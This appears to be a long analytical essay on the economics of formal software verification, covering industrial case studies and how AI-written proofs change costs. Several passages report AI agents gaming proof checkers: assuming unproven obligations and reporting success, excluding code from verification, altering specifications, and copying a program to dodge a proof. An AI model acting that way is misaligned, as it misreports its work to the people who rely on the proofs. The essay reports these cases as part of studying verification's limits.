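Intel had funded academic research on verification before the division bug. According to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), the company formed its own research group in early 1995, finished verifying the arithmetic unit of its next processor in 1998 and has used formal verification in production since 1999. O'Leary, an Intel engineer, puts the cost of a bug at about $1,000 early in the design and up to $1 billion in a finished product. A 2003 analysis estimated that a repeat of the division bug could cost $12 billion at the sales volumes of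 the time.

Arithmetic is well suited to formal proof. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, far too many to test, and a public standard already specifies most of the correct results.

For the Core i7 processor, Intel went further and used proofs in place of most testing of the execution cluster, a major component that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic operation. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that the work took about 20 person-years. If a person-year cost $300,000, an illustrative figure, the total would be $6 million. Intel would recover that by cutting the chance of another $475 million charge by 1.3 percentage points. The extra cost over testing was lower than this, because the team was about as large as an ordinary testing team, or slightly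 larger.

Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any major component, and Intel had to fix them before full production. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, another because the team had not yet verified the logic containing it, and the third because the component correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong.

No rule required Intel to use formal verification, and AMD and IBM adopted similar methods. Intel used the proofs to protect itself, so customers did not have to understand them or pay extra for them.

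### Amazon's access controls

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses formal verification to check who can reach its customers' data. Customers write access policies, and a mistake in one can expose private files to the whole internet. AWS's analysis tool turns a policy into a mathematical formula and searches for a request that the policy would wrongly allow. The tool can also prove that no such request exists. AWS generates about a billion queries of this general kind a day.

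AWS offers the check for access from outside an organisation free of charge. It charges for the newer check on access from inside by the number of critical resources monitored each month, according to Walter, who works for AWS. AWS therefore expects some customers to pay for formal reasoning, though they are buying an answer about their own files.

The company also rebuilt the engine that applies these policies. AWS says the engine handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, the work took four years. Engineers wrote the new engine in Dafny and proved that it meets its specification. To check that the specification matched the old engine's behavior, they compared results on 10^15 real requests before switching to the new engine in 2024.

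Wagner and McLaughlin (2024) report a 65 percent improvement in performance and more confidence in later changes. The two are connected because engineers can attempt bolder optimisations if they can prove that the engine's decisions will all stay the same. No law required AWS to write the proofs, but a faulty engine would harm customers first, and AWS could then lose their trust across its whole business.

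For Cedar, a newer language for writing access policies, AWS chose a cheaper mixture of proof and testing. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified model of 1,673 lines, with another 5,714 lines of proof. The proofs show, for example, that the model denies any request that no policy permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. The 15,693 lines of Rust that customers use have no such proof, so AWS runs millions of random inputs through both versions and checks that the results match.

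The proofs found four bugs and the testing found 21, but ten of the 21 came to light because the Rust code did not match the model. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing a precise specification. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly, but judged that the available tools, including Aeneas, were not ready.

### Microsoft's cryptographic library

Two years later, Microsoft was using an extended version of Aeneas to verify parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that one arithmetic error can undermine the security of a sound design. The company is rewriting some algorithms in Rust and proving that the code meets the published standards.

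*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about 16,700 lines of Rust, which took 237,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, the total would be about $50,000, not counting the salaries of the experts who built the tools and reviewed the specifications. Much of the code is experimental. About 4,100 lines are already in test versions of Windows. They implement SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers.

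Verification exposed an incorrect run-time check in ML-KEM and a fault in SHA-3 that could produce wrong output when a program requested the output in several pieces. An outside audit had independently caught the first and Microsoft's own tests the second, so these bugs are weak evidence that proofs find errors other methods miss. The researchers also found a more dangerous error in an existing version of another algorithm, FrodoKEM. The code shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it could return a value that wrongly depended on a secret.

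The proofs cover heavily optimised code, and the verified ML-KEM runs its main operations 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as Microsoft's older version. They do not cover side channels, such as variations in how long a calculation takes, which can help an attacker work out a key.

Microsoft would bear only part of the loss from a serious flaw. It would have to issue a fix and might lose business, but its customers would suffer most of the damage, and its licences limit what they can recover. American federal agencies must use certified cryptography, but Microsoft can get a software library certified without a proof of correctness. Ho and colleagues note that AWS also has verified code in AWS-LC, the cryptographic library that Galois worked on, and that verified code from other projects runs in Firefox, Signal and WireGuard.

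### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. A thief who finds a bug can empty the contract within minutes, and usually nobody can reverse the payments. The people who run a contract therefore have a strong reason to find bugs before release, although most of the money at risk may belong to their depositors.

Proofs have not made these contracts safe. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* reports that Balancer, a trading system, lost about $128 million in November 2025 although parts of it had been formally verified. About 80 percent of the industry's losses that year came from problems such as stolen keys and deceived employees, which no proof about the code would have prevented.

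Nethermind, which sells formal verification and acknowledges its financial interest, still thinks the industry buys too little of it. It estimates that faulty code caused losses of $500 million to $700 million in 2025, while the industry almost certainly spent less than $100 million on formal verification. That comparison does not establish underinvestment, because formal verification would have missed some of those bugs and cheaper audits could have caught others.

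Nethermind considers proofs most worthwhile for shared infrastructure. One example is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short mathematical certificate that the program ran correctly, so other computers don't have to rerun it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a project with the Ethereum Foundation to verify the cryptographic code in these machines, where a bug in a single step could silently invalidate every certificate. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) presents similar work on another such machine as a response to emerging threats. Without the Foundation's support, this shared software might have been underfunded, as OpenSSL was.

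### Aircraft and trains

Aviation and rail are mixed cases, because regulators demand evidence of safety but generally let companies choose how to produce it. Driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro have run on verified software since 1998. Matra Transport built the software by refining a specification step by step into about 86,000 lines of code and proving each step correct. It skipped unit testing, and later testing found no bugs in the verified code.

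European railway standards highly recommend formal methods for the most critical software but allow other approaches. In aviation, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard explains how proofs can replace some of the required tests. Airbus had already used proofs this way for some of the software on its A380.

Suppose a regulator requires tests costing $5 million but would accept a $4 million proof instead (these numbers are invented). The manufacturer saves $1 million by choosing the proof, even if it places no value on the extra safety. That choice is voluntary, but the regulator has forced the manufacturer to produce expensive evidence of some kind. Without the rule, it might have spent $1 million on testing and written no proof.

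Such rules have not made proofs universal. Harrison names avionics as one of the few niches where formal verification of software is widespread. But Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, says that most developers of high-assurance software, such as software for aircraft and medical devices, do not use formal methods at all.

### What the adopters had in common

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not all of them hold everywhere.

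| | Adopter bears the loss | Repair is expensive | Specification is short and stable | Many users share the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's arithmetic | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS's access controls | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| SymCrypt | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Smart contracts | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Aircraft and train control | Partly | Yes | Often | Yes |

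AWS and Microsoft can update their software quickly, but an update does not recover data that somebody has already stolen.

Having a clear specification and being able to use the same code or proofs many times seem to matter at least as much as who bears the loss. Microsoft verified SHA-3 even though its customers would suffer much of the harm from a flaw, because the standard defines exactly what to prove and the same code runs on a huge number of machines. Intel reused its proofs, many of which derive from those for the Pentium 4. According to O'Leary's presentation, "The cost of verifying is less important than the cost of re-verifying".

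Several adopters also gained something besides safety. Intel replaced tests with formal verification, and AWS got a faster engine that was easier to change. These gains do not depend on whether customers can judge a proof, so the lemons problem could not prevent them.

The four conditions come from successes and may not be enough to predict adoption. The American armed services would suffer directly if an enemy took over their aircraft, yet they made little use of DARPA's verified software. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Industry*, describe successful uses well beyond safety-critical systems, including at ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips. But they chose their examples from their own experience and expertise, to argue for teaching formal methods. A fair test would also count the companies that met all four conditions and still decided against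 proofs.

Wayne argues that proving a program fully correct is a waste of money for most of the industry, because making it 99 percent correct costs much less. Wayne's example of fast progress is a Microsoft project that produced about four lines of verified code a day. Since the argument depends on the cost of proofs, cheaper proofs would weaken it.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Verified code written by AI meets the conditions when it replaces a small component that many programs share. Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The specification fits in a few lines and will not change, but a program that never made any file smaller could also satisfy it. An app that one company uses and redesigns every month is a much worse candidate.

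A controller around an AI agent can meet the conditions too, and AWS already sells one based on Cedar. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the language model as untrusted. The controller sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every action that the customer's policies do not permit. For example, an online shop could let its agent issue refunds below $500, and the controller would reject a larger refund regardless of how the model decided on it.

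AWS also analyses the policies themselves. It can catch a rule that never permits anything, such as one requiring a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, and can show whether a proposed change would make the policies more permissive. The shop pays for bad refunds, its policies are short, and AWS spreads the cost of Cedar over many customers. But the controller covers only actions that pass through it, and it cannot determine whether a $400 refund is deserved.

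A gatekeeper for a power grid would be harder to sell, because it also needs a world model. O'Leary reports that the effort of modelling a component's surroundings already limits the use of formal methods. A chip component's surroundings are mostly other parts of the same design, yet Kaivola's team still had to correct many of its assumptions about them after checking against simulations of the whole chip. A grid's surroundings include the weather and millions of customers. The operator would also bear only a small part of the loss from a blackout.

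The companies in these cases were protecting themselves and their customers, or meeting a regulator's demand for evidence. None voluntarily paid for a proof mainly to prevent a catastrophe that would harm people who had never dealt with them. The advocates' prediction is therefore wrong about verification in general, but these cases do not test it where the externality is largest.

The only condition that a guarantee about a general model's behaviour clearly meets is that many customers would share it. The developer would bear little of the harm from the worst failures and can repair most other failures quickly. The specification is the greatest obstacle. O'Leary notes that Intel's engineers could write clear formal specifications for arithmetic but relied on English text, tables and diagrams for other functions. "Never give harmful advice" is far vaguer than any of those, so even a developer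 that expected to pay for every harm would not know what to prove.

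## Whether AI-written proofs make verification cheap enough

Nobody can yet produce a proof about a general AI model. For ordinary code, the main obstacle to verification has long been the labour of writing the proof, which AI has made much cheaper since 2025. If the cost has fallen far enough, developers may verify their software without a mandate, even if they still bear only part of the harm from its failures.

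### The price before AI

The usual benchmark is seL4, the verified kernel in DARPA's helicopter. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, a system for writing and checking proofs, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At $300,000 per person-year, the figure assumed earlier for Intel's engineers, that work would cost about $6 million, or $690 per line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that even a smaller project, the verified C compiler CompCert, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

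Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. Users bear much of the cost of bugs, which Kleppmann recognises as an externality, but even a developer who bore all of it would have found verification hard and expensive. AI makes proofs less expensive because a language model can write them and a small checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann also expects AI to increase demand for verification, since a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. He thinks verification will probably go mainstream in the foreseeable future, and that engineers' habits will soon hold it back more than the technology does.

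The price of a proof has to fall a long way before developers will buy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flaws in a 5,000-line component would cost its developer $100,000 and its users another $400,000, and that a proof would prevent all of these flaws.

| Price per line | Cost of the proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $690 | $3.45 million | The developer refuses, and is right to |
| $50 | $250,000 | The developer refuses, though the proof is worth more than it costs |
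| $10 | $50,000 | The developer buys the proof |

Refusing verification is a market failure only when the price is between $20 and $100 a line. If the price starts above $100, cheaper proofs can therefore create a market failure, which ends only when the price falls below $20.

### Security software in Ada

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the new costs. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, supervised AI agents that wrote nearly all of a 78,000-line collection of security software, including encryption algorithms, a VPN component and a messaging client. The agents used SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. SPARK's prover splits the claim that a program is correct into small proof obligations, such as showing that a particular calculation never overflows. It proved all 49,280 obligations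 for this software.

The agents wrote the code, the specifications and the tests. When the prover could not establish an obligation, it returned an error, often with a counterexample, and the agent tried again. Philipp chose between the agents' proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs for these modules.

Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp's estimate that verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as long as supervising the agent is based on only one of them, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed six weeks, or about 240 hours, for a comparable version, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on improving the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only.

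The FrodoKEM proof also establishes much less than seL4's. It rules out run-time errors such as overflows but does not show that the program computes the right answer. The same is true of the proofs for every protocol and every other post-quantum algorithm in the collection. The agents did prove full correctness for some components with simpler mathematics, including standard hash functions and AES encryption.

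Several defects remained despite the proofs. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest. The prover accepted the code, and the tests for that size passed, but tests for the larger sizes revealed the error. In the code for SSH remote logins, the agent swapped two fields when computing encryption keys. The prover also accepted this, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the protocol, succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed.

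The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some early obligations it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from verification instead. Some code is legitimately left outside the proof, so an automatic ban on exclusions was impractical and a person had to keep checking them.

### Thousands of lemmas without an expert

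Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested whether AI could write difficult proofs without expert help. They used Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, where a single proof can take an expert days. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in Iris's four core modules and asked Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary coding agent, to write new ones in the proof assistant Coq. The agent had no internet access and could retry each lemma up to 30 times.

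The model proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, 79 percent of them at the first attempt. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. Because the model might have seen the original Iris proofs in training, the researchers also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. It proved those too, though similar proofs existed in Coq.

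Human experts had already done a large part of the work by writing the definitions and lemmas, which broke the theory into steps small enough to prove one at a time. Kan and colleagues leave writing specifications to future research. They also found that a proof checker was not enough by itself, because an agent that can edit the file can delete or weaken a lemma and still pass. So they added a check that every lemma was still there and unchanged.

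Other researchers have used agents on whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, not far from seL4's size. The work took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem, which covers the compiled machine code. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, ten times seL4's ratio. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. But the researchers planned the proof in detail, helped design the specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper.

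*SafeJIT* (2026) reports a faster project. In four weeks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a small JavaScript engine and proved it correct down to the machine code, with guidance from one researcher.

### What seL4's proofs would cost in model fees

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to have AI prove seL4. The current proof involves about 70,000 goals, and its full history contains about 140,000 because developers changed the code and corrected the specifications. An existing AI prover cost an average of $12.60 per problem on several benchmarks. Multiplying these figures gives $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees, compared with roughly $6 million for the original labour. The estimate is rough because the price comes from other problems, and the same prover solved only 54 percent of one mathematical benchmark.

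Fees are already lower than that. The researchers' agent edits a proof as a tree of steps instead of as text, so it does less processing to locate its position in the proof. On problems both could solve, it cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than an agent from Amazon, after adjusting for differences in how the two reused earlier input. It proved 89 percent of the goals in a benchmark drawn from small verified programs, at an average of $3.90 per success. If seL4's goals were equally easy, proving them at that price would cost about $270,000 to $550,000.

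*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries cheap automatic methods first and keeps the expensive model for the hard goals. It cost up to 30.9 percent less than the strongest competitor on problems both solved, when both used the best model tested. It proved all 189 tasks in one benchmark of small programs for $245, or about $1.30 each.

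Larger programs are still difficult. Yao and colleagues' system solved at most 26 of 43 tasks drawn from whole code repositories, and ordinary coding agents solved at most three. Spending more doesn't always help. On the small programs, some of the competing systems solved few additional problems beyond about $5 per problem.

AI has also had only partial success in proving theorems about seL4 itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It proved 52 percent of 660 important seL4 theorems, while an earlier study using GPT-4 proved 27 percent of a different selection. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a success rate of up to 77.6 percent. Stronger models might do better, as the Iris results suggest, but people still have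 to prove whatever the AI cannot.

### Navier–Stokes in 17 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after starting. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

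*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post by John D. Cook, estimates how long people would have needed to formalise the 166-page paper. An old rule of thumb is that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to formalise. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the paper would take 132,800 hours. Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

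That conclusion compares hours of human labour with elapsed time, during which many computers may have been working. At $150 an hour, the labour in Cook's estimate would cost about $20 million. The Lean proof would have to have cost only about $2,500 for the cost in money to have fallen as steeply.

The published figures do not show whether AI-written proofs make verification cheap enough, because none of them separates the cost of writing the Lean proof from the cost of finding the argument. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would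 cost $6.5 million at the same rate.

OpenAI also knew exactly what to prove, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had published an official statement of the problem. Software developers rarely have such a precise statement of what to prove.

### Compute, supervision and specification

Compute is already the smallest part of the cost in some projects. Philipp spent 16 hours supervising three modules, which would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour. The model fees were €150, so free AI would have reduced the total only slightly.

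In other projects, the compute needed for proofs still matters. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Spiwack, an expert in formal proof, describes building a small program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. He wrote the specifications and left nearly everything else to an AI agent. The proofs used roughly 100 times as many tokens as the code, and he often exhausted a weekly allowance in under two days. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found a smaller difference for repairs to existing software. An agent used about 200,000 input tokens per attempt when working unaided and 438,000 when it had to handle the whole process, including the formal work.

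Spiwack found the method considerably faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but slower than just writing the program. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues, by contrast, that verification now saves time, because nobody could otherwise trust code that arrives so quickly. It describes a project in which one person and a fleet of agents designed a verified system, including its chip, in five weeks. Each account rests on a single project. The alternatives to using AI also differ, since Spiwack could have written his small program himself, whereas one person could hardly have built the other system by hand in five weeks.

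Spiwack spent much of his time on specifications. The program's purpose was easy to state, but the proof also needed a 50-line description of what stays true while the program runs. He left things out, so the agent spent a long time failing to prove the result, and he had to try again. The agent sometimes altered his specifications or assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove. It once copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version still worked.

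As proofs get cheaper, specifications make up more of the total cost. If writing and reviewing the specification was 10 percent of a project's cost and AI makes everything else 100 times cheaper, the project still costs 10.9 percent of what it did before, or about one-ninth.

Specifications sometimes take almost no work to write. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal proof into Lean, with a proof that each translation matches the original. Software could generate the specifications because the same definition of correctness applied to every translation. People spent about two working days on the hardest cases, while doing the whole job by hand would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years.

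AI can also make other specifications less work to write. When Spiwack's agent could not prove something, it produced counterexamples that helped him find his mistakes. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications so that developers don't each have to translate the same document. That would have caught both the FrodoKEM and the SSH errors.

### Changing the program later

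Proofs can also take a lot of work to maintain. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of new proof work. It also cites a study of large verification projects in which the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If that pattern holds, a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long.

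Keeping proofs up to date as code changes seems likely to become less expensive. Spiwack found agents effective at updating all the proofs affected by a code change, which is tedious work for people. The SafeJIT agents extended the proof to cover each later feature before merging it, and still finished within the four weeks.

The developer still has to notice when a repair changes what the proof establishes. Spiwack found it very hard to spot altered statements among thousands of lines of new proof, and recommends keeping the important statements separately. He also lost track of how his own proofs worked. One file had more than 7,000 lines, and when the agent was slow, he could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised.

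### Bugs beneath the proof

A proof about a program assumes that the software and hardware underneath it work. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent attacked the verified version of the compression library zlib by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it fail. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program depends on to run.

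The runtime set aside memory for a block of data by adding 24 bytes to the size the program requested. Sizes are stored as 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after 2^64 − 1, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes produced a sum of 23. The runtime then reserved a tiny space and allowed the program to write far more data into it. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

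The agent also crashed the program with a file whose stated size was impossibly large. The code that reads ZIP files, which nobody had verified, accepted that size without checking it.

The proof still has value despite these failures. The same kinds of memory error have appeared in ordinary versions of zlib for decades, and the agent could not find any in the verified code.

Developers can extend a proof to cover machine code, as the xv6 and SafeJIT proofs do, so that it does not depend on a correct compiler. Philipp's proofs still depend on one. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that the field now needs shared foundations most, because researchers have built dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C language and can seldom combine their proofs. Galois could profit from work on shared foundations, but the problem is real. Such foundations could also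 go underfunded for the same reason OpenSSL did.

### Why cheap proofs about code do not cover a neural network's conduct

AI could help prove that the code that runs a neural network is correct, but this would not prove that the network behaves safely. It would show only that the program multiplies and adds the network's learned numbers in the right order. A model that explains how to make a pathogen and one that refuses can run on the same program, because they differ only in those numbers.

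A proof about the model's behavior would have to cover its weights as well as its code. Yao and colleagues note that a program's structure often determines the structure of its proof. Programmers divide code into parts with separate purposes, so a prover can deal with them one at a time. Training adjusts billions of weights together, without dividing them into parts that a prover could handle this way.

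The claim might also be false. If some strange request would make a model give dangerous advice, no amount of computing power will produce a valid proof that it never does. A faster search might help by finding the request sooner, but the developer would then have to change the model and start again.

Harm also depends on what happens outside the computer. To prove that a DNA-making machine is safe, a developer needs a world model that relates sequences to disease. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from this model, but only evidence from biology can show that the model is right. People can use proofs from an unreliable AI only because a checker rejects mistakes. AI could also help write the world model, but nothing would automatically reject its mistakes there. Philipp reaches a similar conclusion about code, that an agent can reliably achieve only what it gets strong feedback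 on.

AI-written proofs are most useful for verifying the ordinary software around a model, such as a controller that stops an agent from issuing large refunds.

### ARIA moves its money

Safeguarded AI, the British programme that had set out to build gatekeepers, had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning it needed. ARIA stopped selecting a team because of rapid AI progress. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that AI would therefore probably gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

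Ammann, the programme's director by May 2026, reports that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Some of these tools will help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases in specifications. Ammann expects specifications to be most of what people still have to trust.

Dalrymple now favoured, as a demonstration, a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. A firewall is much closer to the software that agents can already verify than a neural network that runs the grid would be.

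The programme concentrated on making society more resilient partly because Ammann doubted that countries would agree on gatekeepers in time. Better AI had reduced the need to fund research on writing proofs, but it had not led governments to require them.

### The premises that cheap proofs weaken

Cheap proofs weaken the premise about cost most clearly for small programs with precise specifications. Microsoft estimates a cost of a few dollars per line for verifying its cryptographic code, far below seL4's $690, but the estimate leaves out experts' salaries. The developer of the 5,000-line component in the example would buy a proof at any price below $20 per line.

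Faster proofs also weaken the argument from competition. In the earlier game between two developers, verification took six months, and a developer that verified lost $300 million in business if its rival did not. If that loss shrinks in proportion to the delay, a project as fast as SafeJIT would reduce it to less than $50 million. Both developers would then verify, because the $100 million each gains from verifying would exceed the loss. With a project that took 102 days, like xv6, the loss would still be about $168 million, so neither developer would verify.

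The externality remains, but a lower price makes it easier to overcome. The developer that bore 5 percent of a $1 trillion disaster gained $45 million from verification and refused to pay $200 million for it. If the whole package became 20 times cheaper, it would cost $10 million and the developer would buy it. But if half of the original price was for the specification, the world model and human review, and only the proofs became 20 times cheaper, the total would be $105 million and the developer would still refuse. Even if the proofs were free, the developer would buy the package only if the rest of the work cost less than $45 million.

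Buyers still cannot judge specifications. In the lemons example, true verification added 35 to the seller's cost, and honest sellers survived only if at least 62.5 percent of offers were genuine. Suppose 20 of the 35 paid for a careful specification and 15 for the proof, and AI reduces the 15 to 1. Honest sellers can then survive if at least 27.5 percent of offers are genuine. But a dishonest seller can skip the careful specification, save 20 on every sale, and spend 1 on a valid proof of something trivial.

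## Market failure or rational rejection

Companies may decline verification because it is worth less than it costs, even counting everyone affected. That would be a rational rejection, not a market failure. Both explanations predict that few companies will buy proofs, so low adoption doesn't show which is correct, however long it lasts.

### What clients tell the people who sell proofs

Galois is a company of about 110 people that does research under contract (Dodds 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*), so it has a strong incentive to find customers. Yet most sales calls end without a project, according to the account of selling formal methods that Dodds wrote for Galois.

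Dodds thinks each client has a break-even point, where the gains in security, sales and peace of mind justify the money, time and staff. Proofs often fall short of it because their benefits arrive late. The client pays for definitions and minor lemmas long before the main theorem is worth anything, whereas the first few tests usually find a few bugs. Some clients ask what they could get for a modest budget, and the answer is a few definitions. When Dodds suggests four times as long and eight times the money, most of them don't call back.

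Many developers also see almost no value in having fewer bugs, because they have "priced in" the existing ones. To Dodds's surprise, this includes companies whose products fly or drive. One maker of such high-assurance systems told a colleague of Dodds's it was not interested in a new correctness technology. It believed its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability did not affect its sales. It did want help with compliance testing, because it had to write millions of tests by hand before it could sell anything.

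Dodds considers engineers mostly rational about costs and benefits "within the bounds of their particular systems and problems", and rejects the theory that they neglect formal methods out of ignorance or conservatism. But to reject formal methods rationally, engineers would have to count everyone's costs and benefits. A developer that has priced in its bugs has counted its own repairs and lost sales, but not necessarily its customers' losses, let alone those of strangers. And if reliability does not affect sales, the product may already be reliable enough, or customers may be unable to tell how reliable it is. The sales calls are good evidence that clients know their own interests, but they are equally consistent with a market failure.

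The same gap appears in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, where Dodds imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it verifies GCC, a widely used free compiler, within a year. Dodds bets that people could do it for less than the $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion cost of a series of Marvel films, and says nobody has done it because the benefit would not justify the expense. That may be right, but Dodds gives no estimate of the benefit. Because GCC is free, whoever paid for the proof would collect very little of its value, so nobody would have verified GCC even if the proof were worth ten times its cost.

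### Tests that find more bugs for less money

The case for cheaper methods is stronger because it doesn't depend on who bears the loss. If a dollar of testing prevents more harm than a dollar of proof, third parties are better off with the testing too. Dodds has met clients who wanted a proof but had no test suite, and he could not honestly tell them that a proof was the best use of their money. Galois' own proofs for AWS LibCrypto came after others had spent years auditing the code. Dodds calls this "gold plating" and thinks it limits the market to a few critical components at the most cautious and well-funded organisations.

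*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Alastair Donaldson's career in both fields. He worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years. His team built a tool that proves programs for graphics chips free of data races, bugs in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and interfere with each other. The tool worked on most of the programs they tried. When it failed, it reported a possible race that at first looked just like a real one. Small changes could also make the tool much slower for no apparent reason.

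Around 2014 Donaldson turned to fuzzing. A student's tool that generated random programs soon found more than 50 bugs in the compilers for such chips, with no false alarms. A later tool found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver that the team tested. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Proofs and fuzzing were used to check different software for different faults, so this was not a controlled comparison, but Donaldson, a specialist in proofs who already valued them, found that testing did more good.

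Wayne adds that writing specifications has diminishing returns, since going from 95 to 99 percent correct takes much more work than going from 85 to 95. Cheaper alternatives to proof may also improve. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) observes that developers have stuck with code review and testing because they are cost-effective, and proposes an AI method that would tell correct programs from incorrect ones with perhaps 99.99 percent accuracy. If it works, a full proof would add little for most programs, but it would add more where an attacker is searching for the one case in 10,000 that the method gets wrong.

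### Users who were right to ignore security advice

Security experts have long complained that people choose weak passwords and click through warnings. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that the users are right. Suppose that a fraction p of users fall victim to an attack each year and each suffers harm H. Advice that lowers p by Δp is worth following only if

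cost per user < Δp·H.

Herley applies this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. About 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the average user lost to the attacks.

At twice the minimum wage, a minute a day from 180 million American adults was worth $15.9 billion a year. Phishers stole about $60 million and took up victims' time worth another $96 million. The $60 million includes losses that banks refunded, so users were not just shifting the losses to their banks. Herley's calculations leave out some other costs, such as damage to a bank's reputation, but these would have to be enormous to change the result.

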